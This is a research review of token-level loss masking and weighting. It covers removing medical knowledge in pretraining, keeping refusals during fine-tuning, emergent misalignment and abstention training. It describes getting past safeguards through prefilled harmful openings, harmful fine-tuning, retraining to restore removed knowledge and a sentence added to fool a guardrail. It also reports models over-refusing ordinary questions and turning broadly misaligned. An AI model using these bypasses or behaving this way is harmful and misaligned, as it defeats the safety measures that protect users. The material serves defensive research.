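Their main measure, slowdown, is the computation used to train a filtered model divided by the estimated computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. For the 1.8-billion-parameter model, the slowdown was about 30 times with document filtering and more than 7,000 times with token removal. The model trained with token removal predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the computation. Both slowdowns grew with model size.

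The larger estimate is probably less exact than it looks. In this style of training, computation grows roughly with the square of model size, so a seven-thousandth of the computation corresponds to a model with about 22 million parameters. The smallest model in the series had 61 million, so the estimate seems to extrapolate beyond the measured models. Measuring loss on medical text also favours masking and removal, because both act directly on that loss.

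Testing the models with questions avoids this problem. After training on multiple-choice questions from other fields, the filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology and had no visible effect on scores in other subjects.

Rathi and Radford used a Claude model to judge open-ended answers to common health queries. They write in the text that token filtering made answers correct ten times less often and four times less relevant and coherent. The caption of the figure with the same results gives "up to" 20 times for correctness and three times for the other two. The loss was large in both versions, but the fall in correctness can't be stated more precisely than between ten and twenty times.

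When asked how adults get botulism, the model trained with masked medical tokens gave "Bullying, peer pressure, and social media" as the cause. The model trained with removal instead of masking described a condition of dividing cells. Both models lacked the knowledge but still answered fluently, so filtering a subject does not by itself train a model to say "I don't know".

### Putting the knowledge back

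Anyone who can download a model's parameters can train it further, so Rathi and Radford measured how much medical text each filtered model needed to match the unfiltered one. They compared the filters with RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which scrambles a finished model's internal representation of a subject. At 1.8 billion parameters, document filtering required 1.5 times as much text as RMU, masking required three times as much, and removal required 13 times as much.

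Removal lasted more than four times as long as masking. Only the masked model receives the medical tokens as input, so the gap is a good indication of how much it learns about a subject from context alone, though some of the gap may come from the blanks that removal leaves.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) repeated the comparison on models of up to about one billion parameters. They also tried a harsher treatment called suppression. They dropped the medical documents from ordinary training, but after every 50 ordinary steps they took one step on the most medical of those documents with the sign of the loss reversed, so that the model got worse at predicting them. This amounts to a negative loss weight. The table gives results for their largest models, with losses relative to an unfiltered model. Task loss measures how badly a model predicts the right answers to test questions, so the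 aim is a high task loss on medicine.

| Method | General text loss | Biology task loss | Medical task loss | Medical text needed to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | −0.02 | +0.44 | +1.27 | 0.10 million tokens |
| Document filtering, then RMU | +0.06 | +1.13 | +4.69 | 0.15 million |
| Token removal | +0.06 | +1.01 | +3.04 | 0.23 million |
| Suppression | +0.01 | +0.59 | +4.09 | 2.09 million |

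Token removal again beat document filtering, but by a factor of about two, compared with nearly nine inferred from Rathi and Radford's figures. This study used smaller models and different filter settings, so the results don't contradict each other, but the size of the advantage depends on the set-up. Token removal also harmed performance on biology more than document filtering did.

The absolute amounts matter more to anyone planning to release a model. These models had trained on about 20 billion tokens, and after token removal, a model needed 230,000 more, roughly the length of two novels, to match the unfiltered model on medical articles. Part of that recovery is probably learning how such articles are written, since scores on medical questions recovered more slowly. Even so, masking and removal increase the retraining needed from almost none to a very small amount, and suppression increases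 it by a further factor of nine.

### Poor labels

All these methods depend on correctly identifying the tokens to mask. Rathi and Radford flipped the classifier's labels at random and found that even a small rise in the error rate made filtering much less effective, while further errors mattered less. A model can apparently learn a subject from the few passages the filter misses.

A developer can make up for a weak classifier by flagging tokens more readily. This catches nearly all of the unwanted text along with a lot of harmless text. Large enough models can still learn harmless subjects from what remains, though performance falls somewhat on everything. Classifiers trained on labels for whole sentences or documents worked almost as well as filters for single tokens. Timing mattered more than how detailed the labels were, and masking that began only after 40% of training was about ten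 times less effective than masking from the start.

### Refusing without knowing

Developers also want a model to refuse dangerous questions, which might be harder for a model that has never learned what is dangerous. Earlier research on toxicity suggested this, as do the results of Wang and colleagues. Rathi and Radford tested it by training their largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones, then asking them new questions of both kinds.

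The model with medical tokens removed refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary questions. The masked model refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered one. The model with dropped documents generalised badly, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as health questions. This may depend on the details of training, since document filtering led to few refusals of ordinary questions when the researchers had models produce a single refusal symbol instead of a written refusal.

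The proposed explanation is that the model doesn't need to understand medicine to refuse it. It only has to distinguish tokens it has trained on from tokens it hasn't, which is easy. Abuse is different because it consists mostly of familiar words used in unfamiliar ways. This would also explain why masking brought no benefit. A masked model still receives medical tokens as input during pretraining, so the boundary between trained and untrained tokens is less sharp.

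The same account implies that filtered models should have trouble distinguishing topics within the removed material, and Rathi and Radford checked this. Probes on their filtered models distinguished medical text from other text almost as well as probes on the unfiltered model. But they were much worse at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, because both were unfamiliar to the models. A developer could use removal to make a model refuse all medical questions, but not to make it refuse questions about spreading a disease while answering questions about treating one.

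Lee, Han and Yun (2026) study that finer distinction in *Mark, Don't Erase*. They put a special marker in front of hazardous sentences about biology and continued pretraining on the full sentences, masking the loss only on the marker. Fine-tuning then taught the model to give hazardous answers after the marker and to refuse the same questions without the marker, which users never get.

For a model with 14 billion parameters, this cut accuracy on hazardous biology questions from 79.2% to 17.9%, while general scores fell only from 79.7% to 74.2%. Training on the refusals without the hazardous answers cut hazardous biology accuracy to 1.9% but general scores to 47.9%, because the model also refused much of ordinary virology. Lee and colleagues then varied how many of the hazardous training answers were correct. Across 24 runs, models that had learned more of the hazardous material were better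 at refusing only that material, with a rank correlation of 0.54.

These findings are more compatible than the papers' titles suggest. A model can refuse all questions about a subject without any knowledge of it, but it needs that knowledge to refuse some questions and answer others. Whether to leave the model without the knowledge then depends on who can access its parameters. Lee and colleagues assume that the developer keeps the parameters private, since their model still contains the information it refuses to give.

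Masking the marker may matter more than it appears to. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) compares two versions of a 120-billion-parameter model that differ only in whether the loss covered a similar marker during midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on risky advice, the version with the masked marker was much safer in ordinary use. The researchers don't know why. Still, this was the largest model in any of these experiments, and changing the loss weight of a single vocabulary item altered its behaviour.

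### Routing the gradient

A mask either lets a token's loss train the whole model or blocks it entirely. Cloud et al. (2024) proposed gradient routing, which instead confines what the model learns from unwanted text to a small set of parameters that the developer can delete later. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) improves the method and tests it with imperfect labels. The paper sorts whole examples, rather than tokens, into three groups.

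- Text labelled as unwanted passes through the full model, but its gradient changes only the reserved parameters.
- Text labelled as safe passes through the model with the reserved parameters set to zero, so the model learns to do without them.
- Uncertain text trains everything in the ordinary way.

At the end of training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero. The method tolerates missed labels because the reserved parameters soon specialise in the unwanted subject. When unlabelled text on that subject appears, the model already uses those parameters to predict it, so most of the learning happens in them too.

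Shilov and colleagues measured this by trying to remove Spanish from a small model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. In one run, 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After deletion, the model retained about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from just under one million tokens. A filter would have left all 144 million unlabeled tokens in the training data. The leakage from unlabeled text shrank as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters.

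They also removed knowledge of biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. At any given level of general ability, routing left less of this knowledge than dropping the biology articles, even when the medicine, chemistry and environmental science articles were dropped too. Routing required 5% to 6% more computation. Restoring the knowledge took 92 million tokens after either routing or the stricter filter, compared with 13 million after RMU.

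Because the deletion comes last, one training run yields two models, and a developer could offer the complete one to vetted medical researchers. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) extends this to several removable modules, so that one model can replace five that would each need their own filtered corpus. Shilov and colleagues caution that their models are far smaller than commercial ones, and that they measured prediction loss rather than dangerous abilities. They also expect that, as with filtering, a user can still paste the missing information into the prompt and the model may be able to use it.

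## Token weighting and safety after fine-tuning

Near the end of training, developers usually train a chat model to refuse harmful requests, but later fine-tuning can undo this. Several companies sell fine-tuning as a service, in which a customer uploads example conversations and gets back a model adapted to them. If the examples include harmful answers, the adapted model often stops refusing, and it sometimes refuses less even when every example is harmless. If a small number of training tokens cause this damage, a provider could mask those tokens or lower their weight and still let the model learn the customer's task.

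### Refusals that depend on the first words

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) argues that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a response. The researchers tested Llama-2-7B-Chat and a Gemma chat model on HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions, with GPT-4 as the judge. The Llama model began 96% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The researchers then wrote the start of each answer for the base versions of both models, which had no safety training. Starting with "I apologize, but I cannot" cut the share of harmful answers from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. Base models have already learned from ordinary text that a refusal is seldom followed by compliance.

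Conversely, the chat model produced harmful content 42% of the time after being given the first five tokens of a harmful response, and 57% of the time after being given 40. Safety training can make a harmful answer very unlikely by changing the probability of its first token alone. If that token has a probability of zero, so does the whole answer, even if the model would be certain to continue with the rest once given the first token. Ordinary safety data does little to correct this, because people don't write examples in which an assistant gives half of a harmful answer and then refuses.

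Fine-tuning also has its largest effect on these early tokens. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama model on 100 harmful examples and found that the gradients were largest at the first few positions. The share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps and to 87.9% after six. Harmless data had a similar effect. A chat model usually opens with a phrase such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", but many task datasets start directly with the answer, so the first tokens have a high loss. When the model was fine-tuned on dialogue summaries, the share of harmful answers reached 22.1% after ten steps and only 25.5% after more than 600.

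One remedy is to train on responses that start harmfully and then break off into a refusal, masking the harmful opening so that it serves as context and only the refusal counts toward the loss. Training on 256 such examples, mixed with ordinary ones to preserve the model's usefulness, reduced the success rate of the five-token attack from 42.1% to 2.8%.

Later research has mostly tried to explain this pattern or work around it. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) attributes the pattern to gradients that concentrate at early positions when the loss covers a whole sequence. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) gives conditions under which gradients at late positions stay small throughout training, so the model's predictions there stay close to the base model's.

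*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the tokens that normally open an assistant's turn into the middle of a response and examined the model's internal state there. The later these tokens appeared in the response, the more clearly the state distinguished harmful text from harmless text. At ordinary response tokens, the distinction became less clear with depth. The model therefore still has information about harm late in a response, even though its next-token predictions make little use of it. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current safety training as shallow. In its own design, the model assesses the request and commits to a decision before replying, and training changes the model's predictions throughout this assessment.

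### Constraining the first five tokens

If fine-tuning does its damage at the first few positions, limiting how far those predictions can move should protect the refusals. Qi and colleagues did this with a loss whose gradient is the ordinary one multiplied by a changing weight:

wₜ = 2 / (1 + rₜ^βₜ)

Here rₜ is the probability the model now gives the target token, divided by the probability the original chat model gave it. The weight starts at 1 and falls as training makes the token more probable, and a larger β makes it fall faster. The researchers set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. If training has made a token ten times as probable, its weight is 0.48 at the first position, 0.02 at positions two to five, and 0.89 after that.

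The table gives the Llama model's results as percentages. The second column gives results after training on 100 harmful examples, the third after training on the dialogue summaries, and the last gives accuracy after training on school-level mathematics problems. Warm-up means raising the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps.

| Method | Harmful answers, harmful data | Harmful answers, summaries | Mathematics accuracy |
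|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 1.5 | 1.5 | 25.5 |
| Ordinary loss | 88.9 | 23.4 | 41.7 |
| Ordinary loss, warm-up | 89.4 | 3.8 | 41.6 |
| First tokens constrained | 29.1 | 23.1 | 37.2 |
| First tokens constrained, warm-up | 4.6 | 3.2 | 37.4 |
| All tokens, β = 0.1 | 86.2 | 3.9 | 39.4 |
| All tokens, β = 0.5 | 7.2 | 3.5 | 34.8 |
| All tokens, β = 2 | 0.5 | 2.4 | 2.1 |

On the harmful data, the constraint had a large effect, and applying it mainly to the early tokens balanced safety and learning better than constraining every token equally. A strong constraint on all tokens kept the model safe but stopped it from learning mathematics. On the harmless summaries, warm-up without token weighting gave nearly the whole benefit. The constraint without warm-up did almost nothing there, because every weight starts at 1 and the first few steps can damage safety before the weights fall.

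The method did much worse in other researchers' comparisons. *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025) tested it on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, first with only harmful data and then with a mixture of nine parts mathematics, one part harmful answers and one part safe answers. The paper compares it with two methods that use a guardrail model, a classifier trained to recognise unsafe conversations. One method drops every training example that the guardrail flags. The other, STAR-DSS, has the guardrail read the response in stages and estimate the probability V that it is safe so far. The loss for each stage is

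V × (token loss) + (1 − V) × λ × (distance from the original model)

where λ sets the strength of the second term. STAR-DSS therefore trains normally on safe passages and holds the model near its original predictions on unsafe ones. The table gives the percentage of safe answers on HEx-PHI, and accuracy in mathematics.

| Method | Safe answers, harmful data | Safe answers, mixture | Mathematics, mixture |
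|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 4.9 | 73.9 | 35.0 |
| First five tokens constrained | 35.8 | 44.6 | 8.0 |
| Flagged examples dropped | 56.4 | 83.3 | 35.6 |
| STAR-DSS | 72.1 | 86.1 | 35.1 |

Training on the mixture with the constraint produced a less safe model than ordinary training did, and the constraint prevented most of the learning in mathematics. This result is far from the original one, which may be partly because the settings suited a different model. The constraint also has a structural weakness, because a harmful training answer can open with a harmless passage long enough to push the harmful content past the protected positions.

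Dropping flagged examples did nearly as well as STAR-DSS on the mixture, so weighting within a response added little when the guardrail was accurate. STAR-DSS had a larger advantage when the guardrail made mistakes. Replacing a guardrail that missed 3% of harmful examples with one that missed 18% lowered safety on a second test by 22.9 points for dropping examples and by 3.8 for STAR-DSS. Adding a misleading sentence to the end of each harmful answer caused the better guardrail to miss 34% of the harmful examples, and the safety score for dropping examples fell from 79.2% to 14.8%.

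### TOSS: the difference between two reference models

*Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* looks for harmful tokens at any position. The researchers first compared a fine-tuned model with the original safe model and one they had deliberately made unsafe. At each token, they measured whether the fine-tuned model had moved away from the safe model and towards the unsafe one. The largest shifts were in the first few tokens, as Qi and colleagues had found, but some large shifts also occurred in the middle and near the end of responses. Some of these later tokens were openly harmful words such as "crime", while others looked innocuous.

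They then masked the first five tokens of every response. The model became safer than with ordinary fine-tuning but less useful, because the opening of a harmless answer also teaches the model how to do the task.

Their method, TOSS, trains two reference models from the same safe model. One trains on harmful questions and answers, and the other on a small sample of useful ones. The score of each response token is

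score(xᵢ) = ℓ_useful(xᵢ) − ℓ_harmful(xᵢ) = ln( p_harmful(xᵢ) / p_useful(xᵢ) )

TOSS ranks all tokens in the dataset by score and masks the top 10%. Unlike excess loss, the score doesn't depend on the model being trained, so it only has to be computed once.

Suppose an answer to a question about breaking into a house starts with "Sure", and the harmful reference gives that token a probability of 0.40 while the useful reference gives it 0.05. The score is ln(0.40/0.05), or 2.08. Later in the answer, "lock" follows "pick the", and the two references give it probabilities of 0.90 and 0.80. Its score is only 0.12, because the score depends on how much the references disagree, and either model can finish a familiar phrase. TOSS would probably mask "Sure" and keep "lock", even though the dangerous instructions are in the later part of the answer.

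The training set for the main experiment had 90,000 ordinary examples and 22,000 harmful ones. GPT-4o compared each model's answers with those of a model fine-tuned on the full set, so a score of 50 means no improvement over ordinary fine-tuning. SEAL is an earlier method that learns which whole examples to drop, and TOSS-Pro retrains the harmful reference model on examples that TOSS has found. SlimOrca measures usefulness.

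| Method | Llama-3-8B, HEx-PHI | Llama-3-8B, SlimOrca | Llama-2-7B, HEx-PHI | Llama-2-7B, SlimOrca |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens masked | 65.0 | 48.0 | 49.2 | 52.7 |
| SEAL | 68.8 | 57.4 | 50.3 | 52.5 |
| TOSS | 87.5 | 68.4 | 69.9 | 57.3 |
| TOSS-Pro | 93.8 | 68.9 | 74.4 | 60.7 |

TOSS beat both random masking and removing whole examples on safety and usefulness. Averaging each example's token scores and dropping the worst examples did much worse than masking the worst tokens, so the gain doesn't come from the scores alone. Using only the harmful reference made the model safer but less useful, and using only the useful reference did not make it safer.

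A model can have a high win rate and still be unsafe, because the comparison model had trained on thousands of harmful answers. The researchers report absolute rates for one experiment, in which the training set included examples about breaches of privacy but the harmful reference model had seen none. Harmful answers on HEx-PHI fell from 87.6% with ordinary fine-tuning to 53.0% with TOSS. On a second safety test, they fell from 94.7% to 77.2%, so the model still answered most of the harmful requests on both tests.

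The method also depends on a good harmful reference model. When the reference was trained on 1,300 harmful examples, the Llama-2 model's win rate on HEx-PHI was about 70. The win rate fell to 56.0 with 1,000 examples and 43.8 with 500, which was worse than ordinary fine-tuning. Two rounds of TOSS-Pro raised all three win rates to about 74. On training data with no openly harmful examples, the gain was modest, with HEx-PHI win rates of 55.8 for TOSS and 55.6 for SEAL.

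### Holding fifty tokens near the original model

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, looked for the important tokens in the model's vocabulary. They took safe answers that a Qwen chat model had written to harmful questions, and compared the probabilities that the chat model and its base version gave to every possible next token. The average difference for a token v is

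d(v) = average of [ p_chat(v) − p_base(v) ]

The 50 tokens with the largest differences became the "safety tokens". The top ten include "I", "'m", "cannot", "but", "assistant" and the comma.

The researchers changed the scores of these tokens while a model was answering harmful prompts. Raising the scores cut the share of harmful answers from 33.5% to 0.5%, and blocking the tokens increased it to 41.5%. Doing the same to 50 random tokens changed the share by at most 1.5 points. Pushing a model towards "I" and "cannot" is enough to make it refuse, and would probably make it refuse harmless requests too, though the test didn't include any. Blocking the tokens added only eight points, so the model must have other ways to avoid a harmful answer.

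Their fine-tuning method, PACT, keeps the full loss on every response token and adds a penalty. At each position, the original chat model's probabilities for the safety tokens are multiplied by d(v) and rescaled to sum to one:

q(v) = p_ref(v) d(v) / Σ p_ref(u) d(u)

where u runs over the 50 tokens. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between q and the new model's distribution over the same tokens. The weights therefore apply to vocabulary entries, and the penalty acts at every position, whether or not the training text contains a safety token there.

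The original model is a poor guide when the training example is harmful, because it also becomes less likely to refuse after a harmful prompt and the start of a harmful answer. PACT therefore runs the original model a second time without the prompt and mixes the two sets of predictions. It gives more weight to the predictions made without the prompt when the new model's probabilities are spread over many safety tokens, and less weight to them late in the response.

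The main experiments used 4,500 task examples and 500 harmful ones. After ordinary fine-tuning for mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave harmful answers to 94.5% of prompts from HarmBench, a safety test. The rate was 29.5% with PACT and 7.0% before fine-tuning. Accuracy in mathematics was 81.7% with ordinary fine-tuning and 80.9% with PACT. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, PACT cut the HarmBench rate from 87% to zero without reducing accuracy. The method of Qi and colleagues again did poorly, with HarmBench rates of 80.0% on Qwen and 78.5% on Llama.

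The paper's breakdown of these gains does not match its title, which attributes them to a few tokens. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers that a Qwen model trained to classify news articles gave on three safety tests. Each row adds one feature to the row above.

| Penalty | StrongREJECT | JailbreakBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole vocabulary | 36.7 | 35.0 | 73.0 |
| Safety tokens only | 25.9 | 28.0 | 69.0 |
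| Weighted by d(v) | 18.9 | 23.5 | 51.5 |
| With the prompt-free reference | 6.7 | 5.5 | 10.5 |
| Less reliance on it late in the response | 5.8 | 9.0 | 13.5 |

Limiting the penalty to 50 tokens helped, but the largest gain on all three tests came from the prompt-free reference. No reported result combines that reference with a penalty on the whole vocabulary, so the short token list may not be necessary with it. Safety stayed about the same when the researchers increased the list from 50 tokens to 1,600. Using a reference that the harmful text has not influenced seems to matter at least as much as the choice of tokens.

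### Emergent misalignment

In the experiments so far, the damage was a loss of refusals. Fine-tuning can also change how a model behaves on subjects that the training data never mentions. Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behaviour that follows training on narrow, flawed data. Betley and colleagues first reported it in 2025, after models they had fine-tuned to write insecure code gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. As Masud and Parvez (2026) recall in *TAME*, the flawed code was not sufficient by itself, since presenting the same code as part of a security lesson largely prevented the broader change.

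Other researchers later produced the effect with bad medical, financial and sports advice, and released both the datasets and the fine-tuned models. Masud and Parvez used the medical ones to find out which tokens in the bad advice cause the effect. The dataset pairs 7,049 medical questions with fluent but wrong answers. Masud and Parvez set aside 200 of these pairs for testing, and the answers in the rest contain 409,330 tokens.

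They started from a released Llama model with eight billion parameters that was already misaligned. Its fine-tuning is stored as an adapter, a separate set of parameter changes that can be added to the original model at any strength. For each response token, the score is

score(xᵢ) = ln p_misaligned(xᵢ) − ln p_original(xᵢ)

where the misaligned model has the adapter at full strength. If the adapter raises the probability of "completely" from 0.02 to 0.10, the score is 1.61. If it raises "insulin" from 0.60 to 0.66, the score is 0.10. As a check, the researchers also computed a score with the adapter at a quarter of its strength, and the two rankings agreed well (a correlation of 0.81).

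Masud and Parvez used the same formula as Pang and colleagues did for token cleaning, but their reference model had learned from bad examples rather than good ones, so they masked the highest-scoring tokens instead of keeping them.

The top 5% of tokens held 32% of the total positive score, and the top 10% held about half. To test whether these high-scoring tokens matter, the researchers fine-tuned a fresh one-billion-parameter Llama model on the same text. They compared training on all response tokens, masking the top 40% by score, and masking a random 40%. They then repeated the whole procedure with Qwen models.

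Each trained model answered each of eight non-medical questions 100 times. GPT-4o scored the answers from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers, with 95% intervals in brackets, and the average coherence score.

| Training | Llama-3.2-1B, misaligned | Llama, coherence | Qwen2.5-1.5B, misaligned | Qwen, coherence |
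|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.0 | 87.9 | 0.0 | 89.4 |
| All response tokens | 8.6 (3.0–14.9) | 73.8 | 4.5 (1.8–7.4) | 71.3 |
| Random 40% masked | 8.0 (2.9–14.8) | 75.2 | 6.4 (2.4–11.0) | 71.9 |
| Top-scored 40% masked | 0.4 (0.0–1.1) | 87.4 | 0.1 (0.0–0.6) | 91.6 |

Masking the top-scored tokens cut misaligned answers from 69 of 800 to 3 for Llama and from 36 to 1 for Qwen. A random mask of the same size had no clear effect. The models' input still included all of the bad advice, so the difference comes from which tokens they were trained to predict.

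### Certainty or surprise

To see what kind of words scored highly, Masud and Parvez then sorted tokens using two lists, one of medical terms and one of words that express assurance, play down a problem or generalise. In the Llama model, medical terms make up 2.9% of the text but accounted for 0.4% of the score among the top 1% of tokens. Words from the second list make up 5.3% of the text and accounted for 12.9%. Typical high-scoring words were "completely", "perfectly", "safe", "unnecessary" and "just". The researchers suggest that emergent misalignment depends less on the wrong medical facts than on the unwarranted certainty with which the advice states them.

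Rarity could produce the same pattern, because fine-tuning can multiply the probability of an unlikely token many times, while a likely token has little room to rise. To control for this, the researchers sorted tokens into five groups by their probability under the original model and compared words only within each group. For Llama, certainty words were still over-represented in every group, by a median factor of 1.86. For Qwen, the median fell to 1.10, and to 0.77 after also controlling for differences between whole responses. Rarity therefore accounts for most of the pattern in Qwen, although masking worked just as well there.

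The word list is also a rough measure of certainty, because it includes "not", "can" and "very", which appear in all kinds of sentences, and "usually", "generally" and "typically", which often make a claim more cautious. The certainty explanation is a reasonable hypothesis for one family of models, but the masking result doesn't depend on it.

A simpler explanation is that the mask stopped the models from learning much. The scores correlate with surprise (0.68 in Llama), so the top-scored tokens have unusually high losses and large gradients. The random mask covered as many tokens but removed less loss, so it was a weaker intervention. On the 200 reserved responses, the Llama model with the top tokens masked had a perplexity of 12.5, twice that of the fully trained model. Its coherence was also close to its original level, as expected if the model had changed little.

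Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning*, show how strong this effect can be. They masked the 20–25% of training tokens to which the original model gave a probability below 0.4. This required no misaligned reference model. When they fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on programming problems, the mask reduced the overall size of the parameter changes from 17.75 to 0.55 and nearly eliminated a 35% loss of ability on other tasks.

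Wu, Tam and colleagues' results don't settle the question for emergent misalignment. Training on programming data left refusals almost unchanged with or without the mask, so there was no loss of safety to prevent. Smaller parameter changes also don't fully explain the mask's benefit, because the model still lost 3.5% to 11% of its ability on other tasks when they used other techniques to keep the changes about as small. Masking surprising tokens might still have protected the medical models as well as TAME's scores did. A random mask matched for surprise would test this, but Masud and Parvez leave that experiment for future work.

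Masking the highest-scoring tokens affected the Llama model's predictions unevenly, which is some evidence against the simpler explanation. Compared with random masking, it made perplexity 3.7 times as high on certainty words but only 1.3 times as high on medical terms, so the model apparently did learn some of the medical vocabulary. However, much of this difference follows from the choice of mask, because a model will naturally predict masked words badly and few medical terms were among the highest-scoring tokens. The researchers also don't report whether the masked models still gave bad medical advice.

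The experiment is also small, covering one kind of bad advice, one training run per condition and trained models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. The intervals in the table reflect variation among questions and answers, not variation between training runs. The researchers masked 40% of the response tokens, which is a large share, and didn't try a smaller one. An effect this large in two model families is unlikely to be pure chance, but it doesn't show that a handful of tokens is responsible for the misalignment.

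Emergent misalignment also occurs in much larger models, including the 120-billion-parameter model in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*. For these models, inoculation prompting is a strong alternative to masking. It leaves the token losses unchanged and adds an instruction to each training example telling the model to give dangerous advice. The model then tends to associate the bad advice with the instruction, and behaves better when the instruction is removed.

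In that study, the average rate of misalignment on six tests outside the training topics was 41% without protection. Teaching the model about a special unsafe mode before fine-tuning reduced it to 17%, and inoculation prompting did about as well. Models trained with inoculation prompting also still learned harmless habits from the same data, such as answering in German. Masking the 40% of tokens that fine-tuning changes most would probably prevent the model from learning many of those harmless habits too.

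## Token weighting and honesty

Many of the tokens that Masud and Parvez masked in bad medical advice expressed unwarranted certainty. Accurate training text can also make a model too certain if it states facts that the model has no other grounds for. Researchers have therefore tried weighting the loss so that a model makes fewer false statements or admits when it doesn't know the answer.

### What a fall in false statements can mean

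Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and guesses wrongly on the rest. The table shows how three changes could affect it.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstains | Share of answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60% |
| Learns ten more facts | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70% |
| Declines half of the questions at random | 30 | 20 | 50 | 60% |
| Declines mainly where it would be wrong | 55 | 10 | 35 | 85% |

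All three changes reduce the number of false statements. But the model that learns ten facts still guesses whenever it hasn't learned the answer, and the one that declines at random is no better at distinguishing questions it can answer from those it can't. Only the model in the last row declines based on whether it has learned the answer, and even that model can only answer or decline. A calibrated model would also express the right degree of uncertainty, so that about 70% of the answers it called 70% certain were right.

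### Facts the model didn't know

Fine-tuning can lead a model to hallucinate, or state falsehoods fluently. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) varied the share of training examples that stated facts new to the model, then tested it on questions it had to answer from memory. The model learned the new facts more slowly than examples consistent with its existing knowledge. As it learned the new facts, its tendency to hallucinate rose linearly.

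One explanation is that when training raises the probability of a specific name or date that nothing in the model's knowledge supports, the model learns both the fact and a habit of giving equally specific answers to other questions it can't answer.

Later work fits this account. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes a finding by Kang and colleagues that a fine-tuned model answers unfamiliar questions by imitating the answers given to unfamiliar questions in training. If those answers were confident, the model guesses confidently, so replacing them with "I don't know" should teach it to abstain. Sun and colleagues found that newly learned answers also become more probable in unrelated contexts. The 2025 paper separates types of knowledge and task, which earlier studies had mostly mixed together.

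### Masking wrong answers in a self-check

A model could learn to check its answers before giving them, but the training examples would have to include wrong answers for it to catch. *Do I Really Know?* (Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues, 2026) tries to solve this problem with loss masking. Its method, VeriFY, trains a model on five-stage written self-checks.

1. The model answers a question.
2. A stronger model writes a second question that probes the same fact.
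3. The model answers the second question without seeing its first answer.
4. It answers the original question again, this time with the second question and answer in view.
5. A judge model decides whether the first and revised answers agree. If they do, the example ends with the answer, and otherwise with an admission that the model doesn't know.

In one example, a model is asked who was US president when the first *Peanuts* cartoon appeared. It answers Eisenhower, then names Truman when asked who held office in the year the strip began, and changes its answer to Truman. Because the two answers conflict, the method teaches the model to abstain here, even though the revised answer is correct.

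The researchers kept only examples in which a right first answer led to agreement or a wrong one led to conflict. The training data therefore excludes cases in which the model repeats the same mistake, which are the cases a consistency check is least likely to catch.

Let Hⱼ be 1 if stage j contains a false answer and 0 otherwise. With no masking, the loss covers every stage. Minimal masking leaves out only the false stages:

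L = −Σⱼ (1 − Hⱼ) Σₜ ln p(t | earlier tokens)

where t runs over the tokens of stage j. Span masking leaves out everything up to and including the last false stage, k*:

L = −Σⱼ Σₜ ln p(t | earlier tokens), with j running over the stages after k*

In the *Peanuts* example, both masks cover only the first answer. If the revised answer had also been false, span masking would have removed the first four stages, leaving the judgement and the final reply.

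Altinisik and colleagues trained eight models with 2 to 12 billion parameters on examples built from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. The table gives results for Gemma-2-9B as percentages. A needless abstention occurs when the trained model declines a question that the original model answered correctly. Refusal training replaces the model's wrong answers with "I don't know".

| Training | Right | Wrong | Needless abstentions | Share of answers that are right |
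|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0 | 22.0 | – | 77.8 |
| Refusal training | 64.3 | 6.9 | 13.4 | 90.3 |
| Self-check, no masking | 70.5 | 6.6 | 8.0 | 91.5 |
| Self-check, minimal masking | 74.3 | 9.7 | 4.8 | 88.4 |
| Self-check, span masking | 74.7 | 10.0 | 4.5 | 88.2 |

The self-check clearly helped. Even without masking, it produced more right answers and slightly fewer wrong ones than refusal training, so the model had become better at separating questions it could answer from those it couldn't. The benefit of masking is less clear. Minimal masking raised right answers by 3.8 points and wrong answers by 3.1 points, mainly because the model abstained less. Only 55% of the net extra answers were right, compared with 91.5% of the answers given without masking.

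Whether this is an improvement depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. If a right answer earns one point and an abstention earns none, minimal masking is better for this model only when a wrong answer loses less than about 1.2 points. The study's main measure, an F1 score, counts a wrong answer and a needless abstention as equally bad, though a medical adviser would probably weigh them differently. Minimal masking raised the F1 scores of all eight models by 0.5 to 1.8 points.

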